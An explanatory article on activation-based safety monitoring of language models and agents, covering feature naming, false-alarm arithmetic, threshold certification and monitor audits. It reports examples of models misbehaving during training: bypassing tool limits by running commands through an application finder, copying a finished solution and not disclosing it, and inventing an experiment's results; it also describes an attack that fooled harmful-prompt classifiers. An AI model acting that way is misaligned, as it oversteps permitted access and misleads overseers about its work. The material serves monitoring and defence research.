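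A person or a language model names a feature after reading only the texts on which it is strongest, so the name is a guess about the rest. If a feature's strongest examples are about lying, someone will call it "deception", even if many of the weaker ones are about poker. An alarm threshold usually has to be low enough to include some of those weaker examples. The feature may also miss cases that its name covers. If the dictionary has a separate feature for tax fraud, the "deception" feature may stay at zero on a fraudulent tax return. The work on random networks also showed that features can seem interpretable even when the network has learned nothing.

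### Reading about deception and deceiving

Even when a feature is named accurately, you can't tell from its firing alone what the model is doing. A feature that represents deception could be active when the model summarizes a fraud trial, writes a scene in which a spy lies to a border guard, or tells a user that failed software tests passed, but only the last case should raise an alarm.

Suppose 2% of conversations are about deception and the model deceives the user in 1 in 10,000. A deception feature that fired on all of these conversations and no others would fit its name perfectly, but only 0.5% of its alarms would be correct. Scoring only the tokens the model writes would help when a user pastes in an article about fraud, but not with the spy scene, because the model writes the lies itself.

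A feature can also fire when the model considers doing something wrong and decides against it. Anthropic studied this in Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected partners from April 2026. When its researchers strengthened features related to breaking rules, the model became more likely to break them in some contexts. In others it became more cautious or refused, apparently because the features made the violation more salient. An alarm on such a feature could therefore come just before the model acts cautiously or refuses.

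### The Mythos Preview pipeline

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes monitoring during reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. The transcripts came from these tasks, not from live users. The dictionary covered one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model.

Anthropic began with a list of concepts that included deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, *reward hacking* (earning a reward by cheating) and *evaluation awareness* (recognising a test). An automated pipeline built pairs of texts, one involving a concept and one not, and used them to find features that matched the concept. The team then added features it had noticed while investigating individual transcripts. It can't use those transcripts to measure how well the added features work, because it used them to choose the features. Brain-imaging researchers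 likewise shouldn't measure a correlation on the data they used to select it.

At intervals during training, the team sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript. It flagged a transcript if this maximum was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters, and the pipeline removed clusters in which a feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as reading about a concept or writing fiction that involved it. After another filter for notable or worrying behaviour, people reviewed the most concerning clusters.

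In one flagged episode, the model had a task to do in a web browser and concluded that its tools were inadequate. It looked for a way to run commands directly on the computer and ran them through the application finder. Features for "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" were active while it considered and did this.

Another episode shows that it can be hard to decide whether an alarm is correct. The model had to delete some files, but a bug left it without a tool for doing so. It emptied the files instead, which was a valid solution. While it considered this, a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. A reviewer looking for harmful actions might count this as a false alarm. Anthropic considered it worth flagging, because rewarding a model for something it represents as wrong could encourage worse behaviour elsewhere. Any measurement of the panel's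 precision would depend on whether reviewers counted such cases as false alarms.

Anthropic sometimes used training to fix problems that the features had revealed, but it never rewarded or penalised the model for the features' activations. This helps keep the features useful as alarms, since a model trained to keep those activations low might learn to misbehave without activating the features.

### Why the filters do most of the work

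A threshold at the 99th percentile fixes how often a feature fires, whatever the feature detects. If the training transcripts resemble the calibration set, a feature for semicolons and a feature for deception will each flag 1% of them. If they don't, the rate could be quite different. Long transcripts, for example, tend to have higher maxima, as Google found with its probes, so a threshold calibrated on short transcripts would flag too many long ones.

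Anthropic doesn't give the number of features in its panel. With 50 independent features, the share of ordinary transcripts that at least one of them would flag is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

Features that tend to fire together would flag fewer transcripts. But if the figure were 39%, a flag would be very weak evidence of harm. Even if the panel caught every harmful transcript, a flag would multiply the odds of harm by only 1/0.39, or about 2.5, whereas a single feature with perfect detection at the same threshold would multiply them by 100.

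Suppose Anthropic sampled 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 were concerning, and the panel caught 90 of those. It would also flag about 39,500 ordinary transcripts, for a precision of 0.23%. The later steps would have to discard 99.8% of the false flags, without losing any of the 90 real ones, for half of the transcripts that reach people to be concerning. In this example, the system's accuracy depends mainly on how well Claude sorts transcripts.

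Clustering reduces the work of reviewing flags, because a single decision can dismiss thousands of spy novels, but that decision can also dismiss a real case grouped with them. The description suggests that Claude does the sorting by reading the transcripts. If so, it may discard cases that look innocent in the text, which developers monitor activations partly to find.

Checking the discarded transcripts would take a lot of reading. If a person read 400 of them at random and found nothing concerning, up to about 0.75% of all the discards could still be concerning. With 39,500 discards, that would be nearly 300 transcripts, more than the total number of concerning ones in the example. A better test would add transcripts known to be concerning to the sample and count how many reach the reviewers.

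### What changed in later system cards

For Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, Anthropic used the same concepts and 99th-percentile threshold. Features related to distress flagged transcripts in which the model kept switching between answers. Features related to cheating and evaluation awareness flagged solutions the model had built around a narrow test case.

Anthropic also worked in the opposite direction, starting with transcripts that had already raised concerns for other reasons and giving a Claude-based investigator tools to examine their activations. In one transcript, a user asked about an image that wasn't there. The model made up a description and never mentioned the problem in its written reasoning, but a "missing attachment" feature was active. Here the feature helps explain an existing alarm, and the investigator starts with a much higher base rate of real problems than a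 monitor that searches all transcripts.

A third method for Opus 4.8 used a *natural language autoencoder*, which translates an activation into a short text description. Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of training episodes, translated the activations at 50 random tokens in each, and had Claude judge whether each description was about a grader. About 5% of episodes showed signs that the model was thinking about a grader when neither the prompt nor its output mentioned one.

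The judge can make a mistake on any of the 50 descriptions in an episode. If one positive verdict is enough to count an episode, and the judge or the translator is wrong for 1 in 1,000 tokens, independently, then errors alone would produce a rate of 4.9%. Anthropic notes that it looked at only a small fraction of the tokens, so 5% could be an underestimate, but it also says it doesn't trust the pipeline to give precise rates. Running the same count on episodes known to be free of such thoughts would help show how much of the 5% comes from errors.

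For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic switched from dictionary features to trained probes and ran them on every transcript for most of the later stages of training. Claude clustered and filtered the highest-scoring transcripts as before. A probe for boredom flagged one transcript in which the model had found the finished solution to its coding task in the project's history, copied from it, and reported the result without mentioning this. The alarm was useful, but nobody could have inferred the reason from the probe's name, or used its accuracy on boredom to predict its detection rate for cheating.

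By September, Anthropic had reversed the order. For Fable 5.1, it started with transcripts that its behaviour monitoring had flagged, then used the natural language autoencoder to investigate what the model had represented internally. In one conversation, the model had no way to run code but wrote that one version of a game strategy "wins decisively" in its runs. The translated activations described an invented experiment. This approach avoids most of the false alarms that come from searching all transcripts, but it can find only cases where the behaviour already looked suspicious.

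None of these four cards gives the share of this monitoring's flags that were correct. The Mythos Preview card does give a false-positive rate of about 2% for a monitor that reads text, measured on harmless transcripts in a test of covert sabotage. A similar figure for the feature panel would have shown how much the filters had to remove. The published episodes show that the method can find real problems, but not how many false alarms Anthropic dealt with to find them.

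### Accuracy compared with probes

Anthropic had compared features with ordinary probes two years earlier. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained one classifier on the strengths of all the features and another on the raw activations, both to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. The team asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

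On synthetic prompts, the features did about as well as the raw activations or slightly better, if the classifier used each feature's maximum over the whole prompt. On prompts written by people, using only the last token worked better, and raw activations did slightly better than features from the million-feature dictionary. The team also had to train the dictionaries on extra biology text to get good results, so a general-purpose dictionary might do worse.

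Features had their clearest advantage on prompts in unfamiliar forms. The team translated a test set into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, and also encoded it in base64, which represents text as a string of letters and digits. The feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 on these prompts, compared with 0.90 for the raw-activation classifier. In one example, a biology student asked about the complications of pneumonia. The raw-activation classifier changed its label when the question was in text-message spelling, while the feature classifier correctly labelled both versions harmless.

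How much this would help a monitor depends on the threshold. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.96 would mean detecting 56% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, and 0.90 would mean detecting 30%. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the figures would be about 4% and 0.7%, so the feature classifier would still catch several times as many harmful prompts but miss nearly all of them.

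Larger comparisons have been less favourable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared feature-based probes with standard methods on 113 datasets. They concentrated on conditions where they expected features to help, including scarce data, wrong labels and classes of very unequal size. Feature-based probes sometimes outperformed the standard methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods and picking the best method for each dataset brought no consistent improvement. The condition with unequal classes is the closest to monitoring, where harmful examples are rare.

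In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The team tested detectors of harmful intent in users' prompts, including on jailbreaks unlike the training examples. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on these jailbreaks. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe trained on activations that the autoencoder had rebuilt also did worse than the ordinary probe, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some of the information useful for detection. After these results the team deprioritized research on sparse autoencoders.

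The single-feature result matters most for a panel like Anthropic's, which flags a transcript when any one feature is high. Such a panel can miss harm that raises each of 20 features only slightly. A combined score would catch more of this harm, but weighting the features requires labelled examples, and a developer who has those could train an ordinary probe instead.

Bricken and colleagues tested detectors on unfamiliar data using translated prompts, and Google DeepMind did so using jailbreaks, but they got conflicting results. The studies used different models, dictionaries and prompts, so a developer can't assume that either result will hold for a new task. On balance, the evidence favours starting with a probe on raw activations. Bricken and colleagues call this a strong baseline and note that features add considerable complexity.

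The Japanese online retailer Rakuten has nevertheless chosen features for a product. It worked with the interpretability company Goodfire on a detector of personal data, such as names and addresses, in messages to its AI agents. They trained the detector on synthetic messages to avoid using customers' private data, and Goodfire reported in 2025 that it was far more accurate than a prompted language model of the same size. Personal data is common in messages to a shop, so detecting it is easier than finding one deceptive transcript in thousands.

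### What features offer in exchange

People usually favor features because the dictionary needs no labels, but Anthropic still needed pairs of contrasting texts to decide which features to monitor. The same pairs could have trained a probe, for instance by subtracting the average activation of one group from that of the other. Features save more effort when nobody knows in advance what to look for. An investigator can list every feature that was active on a strange transcript, notice one such as "missing attachment" and monitor it from then on. A probe can find only what someone thought to train it for, unless it happens to fire on something else, as the boredom probe did.

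A panel is also easy to extend. In many autoencoders, a feature's strength is a single weighted sum of the activation, with small or negative values set to zero, so computing it takes no more compute than running a linear probe. Once the dictionary exists, adding another concept requires only a search through it. However, every added feature brings its own false alarms.

The other main argument is that people can inspect the errors. Bricken and colleagues examined the features their classifier relied on most and found one that responded to academic formatting instructions, such as "use 2000 words and italics for headers". The classifier treated it as strong evidence that a prompt was harmless. The feature was active in 10% to 15% of the examples in several synthetic datasets, and most of those were harmless, so the classifier had learned a real pattern in the data that had nothing to do with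 biological weapons.

The team turned this into an attack. It took 300 harmful prompts that the classifiers had recognised and made three versions of each, with different endings about word counts and keywords. The classifiers labelled almost all of the 900 new prompts harmless. The attack also worked on the raw-activation classifier, so inspecting the features had exposed a fault in a detector that didn't use them. The team then examined the raw activations directly for a similar weakness and found polite phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which had little effect.

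The same kind of inspection can explain false alarms. Bricken and colleagues built a small decision tree from three features, which respond to dangerous pathogens, aerosolization and keeping a pathogen alive. The tree was less accurate than the main classifier, but if it flagged a question about asthma inhalers, a reviewer could see that the aerosol feature was responsible. With a probe on raw activations, the reviewer would see only a score and have to guess the reason by rewording the question.

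Kantamneni and colleagues also weaken this argument. They found that features could reveal misleading patterns and poor labels in a dataset, but that simpler methods without a dictionary could do much the same. Features are still reasonable to use for inspection, but a developer doesn't need to use them for alarms too. A probe could do the screening, and the features could help people understand what it flagged.

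### Choosing features from a large dictionary

Picking features by how well they match a set of labels is a multiple-testing problem. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can limit the share of chance matches among the chosen features, but it does not remove features that pass only because they correlate with a useful one. If deceptive transcripts in the dataset tend to be long, a feature for long documents will pass, even when it adds no information beyond the other features.

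*Model-X knockoffs*, a method from statistics, address both problems. For each feature, the researcher generates an artificial copy, called a knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other features but which the researcher makes without looking at the labels. A classifier then trains on the real features and the knockoffs together. Each feature gets a score

W = |weight of the real feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

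If a feature adds no information about the labels, its knockoff is just as likely to get the larger weight, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many useless features have W at or above t. The researcher chooses the smallest t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and keeps the features with W of at least t. This limits the expected share of useless features among those kept to q. For example, if 40 features score 0.2 or more and three score −0.2 or less, the ratio is 4/40, which just meets a target of 10%. Because of the 1 in the numerator, a target of 10% allows the method to select ten or more features or none at all. It could easily return nothing for a harm that only five features reflect.

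Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the method to Pythia-70M, a small research model with a dictionary of 32,768 features. He kept the 512 features with the highest average activation and tested which were related to whether a film-review sentence was positive. With 4,096 sentences and a target of 10%, the method selected 129 features. By the formula, at most 11 features could have scored at least as far below zero as the threshold was above it, since (11 + 1)/129 is 9.3% and (12 + 1)/129 would exceed the target.

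Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 features carry information about sentiment, which is plausible. The further conclusion that the rest are noise or spurious doesn't follow, because knockoffs limit false discoveries but not missed ones, so some of the 383 rejected features may be informative. The method is especially likely to miss near-duplicates, because a classifier can use either one and neither gets much more weight than its knockoff.

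The 10% guarantee also depends on knockoffs that imitate the features correctly. Enkhbayar generated them as though the features were normally distributed. Real dictionary features are never negative and are usually zero, and one of the highest-scoring ones was active on only 5.2% of sentences. A normally distributed copy of it would almost never be exactly zero. A classifier might give the real feature more weight than such a copy for reasons other than the information it carries, and then W would no longer be equally likely to be positive or negative for useless features. Enkhbayar measured the reported 77.4% accuracy on the classifier's training sentences, so that figure doesn't measure how well the selected features would work on new text.

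The study's first step, keeping the features with the highest average activation, would be the most damaging for a monitor because it favours features that are active often. A feature that fires only when a model sabotages its own training would have an average close to zero, so this step would remove it before any testing. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the step may miss rare but important features. The step was necessary because the method must estimate how all the features vary together, which takes more examples than features.

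Even perfect knockoffs would test only whether features predict the labels. The academic-formatting feature did predict the labels in Bricken and colleagues' data, so a sound test could select it. A feature that fires on 2% of deceptive transcripts and 1% of honest ones would also pass with enough data, although nearly all of its alarms would be false when deception is rare. A 10% false discovery rate among features therefore doesn't mean that 10% of the alarms will be false.

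### What the selection scores identify

Developers also strengthen or remove features to change what a model does, and they often choose those features by scoring how closely each one tracks a behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that these scores don't in general indicate what an intervention will do.

In their simplest example, two features always have the same value, but the model's output depends only on the second. A probe on the first feature predicts the output perfectly, yet changing that feature alone doesn't affect the output. More generally, ordinary prompts vary the activations only in certain directions. Two models could give identical outputs on all those prompts and still respond differently to a push in some other direction, and no score calculated from the prompts could tell them apart.

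Guo and colleagues measured the mismatch between a feature's discovery score and the effect of removing it. They tested four language models on tasks such as naming the language people speak in a country. When Gemma 2 9B had to complete a sentence about Turkey, it gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature with the highest discovery score hardly changed this probability, but removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers chose this example after seeing the results, but the overall pattern was similar. The mismatch appeared even though they had selected their candidate features with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate.

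They also compared two ways of predicting whether removing a feature would raise or lower the probability of the answer. The first used the model's *gradient*, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation, and got the direction right in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. The second used a linear probe and was right in only 17% to 35%. Part of the gap arises because the probe read only the last token. It predicted no change for features that never fire there, and the researchers counted those predictions as wrong.

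This is less of a problem for alarms than for interventions. An alarm needs a feature that is high when the model deceives and low when it doesn't, whether or not the feature causes the deception. In the two-feature example, the first feature would work perfectly as an alarm as long as both features had the same value. Guo and colleagues likewise consider discovery scores useful for finding candidates.

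It matters more when a developer treats the feature's name as an explanation. A high score for "strategic manipulation" might lead someone to say that the model acted in order to manipulate, or to suppress the feature to try to prevent such actions. Both uses, unlike raising alarms, need a separate test, because in experiments on Mythos Preview, strengthening the rule-breaking features had opposite effects in different contexts.

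## Agents: counting alarms per task and certifying a threshold

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps. It calls tools such as a web browser or a command line, and reads the results before deciding what to do next. A monitor that scores every step can raise a false alarm at each one, much as a probe has more tokens to misclassify in a long prompt. A false-positive rate for an agent therefore means little without its *alarm unit*, the unit by which the operator counts and handles alarms, which could be a token, a step, a conversation or a whole task.

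### From steps to tasks

Suppose 5% of harmless steps raise an alarm, independently of one another. By the any-alarm formula, a harmless task of ten steps has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of at least one false alarm. With twenty steps, the chance is 64%.

Steps in the same task usually share a user, a set of files and a subject, so they are unlikely to be independent. Without any assumption about how they depend on one another, a task with n steps and a false-positive rate of p per step satisfies only

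p ≤ false-positive rate per task ≤ min(1, np)

As with a panel of signals, the false alarm rate per task depends on how often the false alarms coincide. If a task has ten steps, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the rate per task could be anywhere from 5%, if the alarms always coincide, to 50%, if they never do. Testing more individual steps doesn't narrow this range. The developer has to run the monitor on whole harmless tasks and record the highest score in each, because a task raises an alarm exactly when its highest score reaches the threshold.

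### Who pays for a false alarm

A false alarm on a token can cut off a reply and force the user to ask again, while a false alarm on a step may only delay the agent. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier checks risky commands before they run. It uses text rather than activations, but its alarms add up in the same way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a false-positive rate of 0.4% per tool call, measured on 10,000 calls by the company's staff. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system prompts a person to step in, or ends the task if the agent is running unattended.

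If each call had an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, any given three calls would all trigger one about once in 16 million. In practice this probably happens far more often, because a blocked agent may well try something similar next. Under the same assumptions, a session of 26 calls would have a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block, though some of those blocks were presumably correct.

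Asking a person to approve every step works badly. Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve commands one at a time, and users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This comes close to measuring the tolerance for false alarms that Axelsson had to guess. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful.

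When each alarm covers a whole task, a reviewer may have to read everything the agent did. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) notes that developers often set such monitors to flag borderline cases too. It proposes identifying which alarms are probably false by using known-safe runs that the monitor cleared.

### Gao's audit of four benchmarks

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), Xueping Gao of Alibaba Cloud used four benchmarks to test whether activation monitors that rank cases well also work as alarms. One was McKenzie and colleagues' collection of high-stakes requests. In another, LASR, the monitor predicts whether a small Llama model is about to refuse a request. The other two involve agents built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In AgentDojo, the agent reads a tool result containing a *prompt injection*, an instruction that an attacker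 has planted, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry it out. In ST-WebAgentBench, the agent operates business software through a browser, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will fail.

Gao fixed the thresholds before testing. Gao trained the monitors on one set of cases and used them to score a separate calibration set. Gao took the highest score from each harmless calibration case and chose the lowest threshold that would keep the false-positive rate within 5%, or within 10%, with 95% confidence. Gao then used each agent benchmark's test set once, with no retraining or adjustment, and didn't rerun attempts that crashed. Gao had fixed the whole plan in advance for these two benchmarks, but had seen earlier results for the other two.

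| Benchmark and monitor | AUROC | Caught, 5% setting | False alarms, 5% setting | Caught, 10% setting | False alarms, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests, activations and text | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% | 74% | 2.3% |
| LASR, activations and text | 0.935 | 72% | 2.4% | 78% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, last token's activation | 0.803 | 5% | 0% | 53% | 18.7% |
| AgentDojo, average activation | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
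| ST-WebAgentBench, last token's activation | 0.874 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |

Gao had required 80% detection at both settings, and no monitor reached it. Activations still helped on the first two benchmarks. At the 5% setting, adding them to a text-only monitor raised detection from 38% to 64% for high-stakes requests and from 61% to 72% for LASR.

In the AgentDojo test, the agent attempted each case ten times, because Gao wanted to know what would happen in a system that retries. A case counts as a false alarm if any of its harmless attempts reaches the threshold, and as caught if any of its harmful attempts does. Some cases had both kinds of attempt and count in both rates. The monitor that used the average activation caught none of the 38 cases that contained a harmful attempt. Its AUROC of 0.922 isn't comparable with that detection rate, because the AUROC was calculated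 on individual attempts rather than cases. Gao had designated this monitor as secondary before the test. The main monitor had a lower AUROC, calculated on cases, and caught only two of the 38.

At the 10% setting, the main monitor's threshold was just above the fifth-highest score among 100 harmless calibration cases. About 4 of the 75 harmless test cases should have exceeded it, but 14 (18.7%) did. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more would have been only 0.2%. A version that also used text and a monitor that used text alone each flagged 15 (20.0%), so the shift lay mainly in the cases and not in anything specific to activations. Several AgentDojo cases can also share one user task, so the 100 calibration cases may have contained less independent information than their number implies.

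The averages also hide differences between settings. At the 5% threshold, both of the text monitor's false alarms came from tasks in Slack, the workplace messaging app. Its false-positive rate there was 14%, compared with 2.7% overall.

The text monitor caught fewer harmful cases as the number of attempts per case increased. With a freshly calibrated 5% threshold, it caught 36% with one attempt, 19% with three, and 5% with ten. More attempts give each harmless case more chances of a high score, which pushes the threshold up. But the one-attempt analysis included only 14 harmful cases, and detection at the 10% setting ranged from 5% to 94% depending on which of the ten attempts Gao used.

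These are small samples. Even a monitor that caught 9% of harmful cases could plausibly catch none of 38, and Gao had required at least 40 such cases before treating the AgentDojo test as adequate. Both agent benchmarks used one layer of the same small model, and AgentDojo covered only one kind of attack. The audit therefore shows that a good AUROC doesn't establish a usable alarm, but it can't show how often activation monitors fail in practice.

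### How a high AUROC can go with no detections

Suppose a monitor scores 100 harmless tasks and 100 harmful ones. Eight of the harmless tasks involve resetting passwords, and these score 0.9. The other 92 score 0.2, and every harmful task scores 0.6. A random harmful task outscores a random harmless one 92% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92. Keeping false alarms to 5% requires a threshold above 0.9, so the monitor misses every harmful task. If the operator can accept 8% false alarms, a threshold of 0.6 catches all 100.

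Another monitor might give all the harmless tasks a score of 0.2, 92 of the harmful ones 0.6, and the remaining eight 0.1. Its AUROC is also 0.92, but it catches 92% of harmful tasks with no false alarms. With a 5% limit on false alarms, a detector can have an AUROC of almost 0.95 and catch no harmful tasks.

Training for a better AUROC can make an alarm worse. In an exploratory test on LASR, Gao trained a probe for false-positive rates below 10%. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% setting rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. However, Gao had already seen the test results, and a similar attempt for the 5% setting reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

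An AUROC for whole responses also doesn't measure when the alarm comes. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied responses in which a model gets stuck repeating itself until it reaches its length limit. A rule that fires when a response reaches the limit has an almost perfect AUROC, but it fires too late to prevent the repetition. The team trained probes to give earlier warning, with thresholds that allowed alarms on 5% of healthy responses. For one model, Apertus-8B, the AUROC was above 0.96 at every layer probed, but the probe on the best layer flagged seven times as many of the 256 tokens before the repetition began as the probe on the worst layer.

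Monitors for agents have the same problem. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors that read the logs of agents' runs. One simple anomaly detector flagged every failed run on three of four benchmarks, but on average with only 4% to 8% of the run left. Such late alarms might be enough for a reviewer sorting finished runs, but they are little help to an operator who wants to stop an agent before it deletes something.

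### How many harmless tasks certify a threshold

A developer might set a threshold for a 5% false-positive rate by choosing the score that 5 of 100 harmless tasks exceed. If the tasks are independent, the true false-positive rate will be above 5% about 62% of the time, because the 100 tasks may happen to include too few high scores, which makes the threshold too low. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) shows this failure in a simulation and proposes choosing a stricter threshold from the ranked scores.

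The argument behind that choice is short. Let a be the highest false-positive rate the developer will accept, and let c be the score that exactly a share a of all harmless tasks would reach. Nobody knows c, but any threshold at or above it is safe. The developer scores m harmless tasks, taking the highest score from each, and sets the threshold just above the highest of all. This threshold can be too low only if all m tasks scored below c. Each does so with probability 1 − a, so for independent tasks the chance is

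(1 − a)^m

For 95% confidence this must be at most 0.05, which gives

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − a)

*Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that with fewer than the minimum number of tasks, even the highest score isn't a safe enough threshold, and every lower score is worse. The last column of the table gives the average false-positive rate of a threshold set with that minimum number.

| Highest acceptable rate | Independent harmless tasks needed | Average rate obtained |
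|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3.3% |
| 5% | 59 | 1.7% |
| 1% | 299 | 0.33% |
| 0.05% | about 6,000 | 0.017% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 1 in 300,000 |

For low rates, the minimum is about 3/a examples. With so few, the certified threshold is usually about three times stricter than intended, so the monitor misses harmful tasks that it could have caught within the budget. Nuclear engineers call the same rule Wilks' formula and use it to set safety limits from as few as 59 computer simulations. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, warn that the resulting limits tend to be much too conservative. With more examples, the developer can set a less conservative threshold by using a lower-ranked score. The second-highest score is safe at 5% with 93 examples, according to *Estimation of a quantile by Wilks'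 method*, a page in the documentation of the OpenTURNS statistics library.

This may explain some of the missed cases in Gao's audit. The audit had only 69 harmless calibration examples for high-stakes requests, so the 5% threshold had to be above all of their scores. The monitor's actual false-positive rate was 0.7%, and a lower threshold would presumably have caught more of the high-stakes requests.

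Repeated runs of one task don't count as separate examples. Suppose a developer runs six harmless tasks ten times each and counts 60 scores, one more than the minimum of 59 for 5%. If all the runs of a task score alike, there are only six independent draws, and the chance that the threshold is too low is 0.95^6, or 74%, instead of 5%. If the runs vary somewhat, the chance is between those two figures, but the developer can't assume how much they vary. It is safe to use only the highest score from each task, as Gao did.

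ST-WebAgentBench had too few examples to certify a threshold. Its test set contains 2,237 scored steps, but its calibration set has only 23 independent harmless request templates, and certifying a false-positive rate of 5% requires 59, or 29 for a rate of 10%. A threshold just above the highest of the 23 scores would have had a 31% chance of exceeding a 5% false-positive rate and a 9% chance of exceeding 10%. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold, and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao reports this as an abstention rather than a false-positive rate of zero, since a monitor that is switched off would also have a rate of zero. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses the same minimum and sets an infinite threshold when there are too few examples. A developer could instead accept 91% confidence that the rate is at most 10%, or certify a rate of 12%, but loosening the standard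 after counting the examples would defeat the purpose of fixing it beforehand.

### Risk control for step-by-step monitors

Gao's method builds on earlier work on monitoring a model while it generates text. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) use a second model to score how safe the output looks after each step, and raise an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. They define the false-alarm risk as the probability of an alarm at any step in a safe sequence, so the calculation already accounts for checking many steps.

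They offer two guarantees. The weaker one, from a method called conformal risk control, keeps the risk within a target ε only on average over calibration sets, like the proof by Bates and colleagues. If k of n safe calibration sequences would raise an alarm, the threshold is acceptable when

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

For a 5% target, 19 sequences are enough if none raises an alarm. But if the sequences are independent and the threshold is set at their most extreme score, the true rate exceeds 5% for 38% of calibration sets. The stronger guarantee keeps the risk within the target for all but a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 5%, and generally needs more data.

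Like conformal p-values, both guarantees assume that calibration and future sequences are *exchangeable*, meaning that if they were shuffled together, no one could tell statistically which were which. The apparent shift in AgentDojo would break this assumption. Gao says the stronger guarantee also requires independent sequences.

The weaker guarantee holds only on average, so the actual false alarm rate can be above or below the target, and Huang and colleagues' results include both. They calibrated on the highest score in each successful run, with a target of 10%. On τ²-Bench, which includes customer-service tasks, the actual rate averaged between 10.8% and 13.1%, depending on how far ahead the monitor looked. All 18 monitors they trained for this benchmark exceeded 10%, but the monitors shared the same test runs, so their results are not independent. On WebArena, a set of browser tasks,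 the average rates were between 7.2% and 9.1%.

Schirmer and colleagues tested their thresholds on solutions to maths problems and on harmful conversations. False alarms stayed within the targets, which ranged from 5% to 50% in the maths tests. The detection rate depended on the quality of the scores. It was close to 100% on a dataset the scoring model had been specially trained for, and below 80% on another without that training. They also tried using the model's own confidence in each word as the signal, which takes almost no extra computation. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, this caught around half of the wrong maths answers, while the separate scoring model caught more than 90%.

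Using one threshold for every step doesn't account for how the evidence builds up. After each step, Sadhuka and colleagues estimate how many times more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. This ratio is an e-value. If the estimates were exact, the ratio would reach 20 in at most 5% of successful runs, however long they were, and the developer would need no calibration set to choose the threshold. The estimates aren't exact, and when Schirmer and colleagues tested the version without calibration, it exceeded its false-alarm targets of 5% and 10% on one of their models. Sadhuka and colleagues recommend setting the threshold from ranked maxima, as in the 59-task rule. In Schirmer's maths tests, Sadhuka's monitors caught more wrong answers than a single threshold did, but caught them later in the solution.

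Even with a certified false-alarm rate, the fraction of alarms that are correct depends partly on how often the agent fails. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) certified an alarm for an agent that operates a desktop computer, using only successful runs for calibration. The monitor tracks outward signs, such as repeated actions and unusual changes on the screen. With the false-positive rate limited to 10%, the actual rate was 6.6%, and the monitor caught 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended. The agent failed on 71 of 361 tasks, so about 61% of alarms would be correct. If it failed on 1 task in 1,000, the certificate would still hold, but with the same error rates only about 0.6% of alarms would be correct.

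## Model updates: when a fixed threshold stops meaning what it did

A certified threshold holds only for the model on which the developer measured it. A new version of the model produces different activations for the same message, so the probe gives it a different score. The monitor keeps running with the old probe weights and threshold unless someone tests it again. This is most likely to happen to a company that builds on another developer's model and doesn't control when a new version arrives. A laboratory that trains both the model and the probe can refit the probe before each release.

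### A shift that leaves the ranking intact

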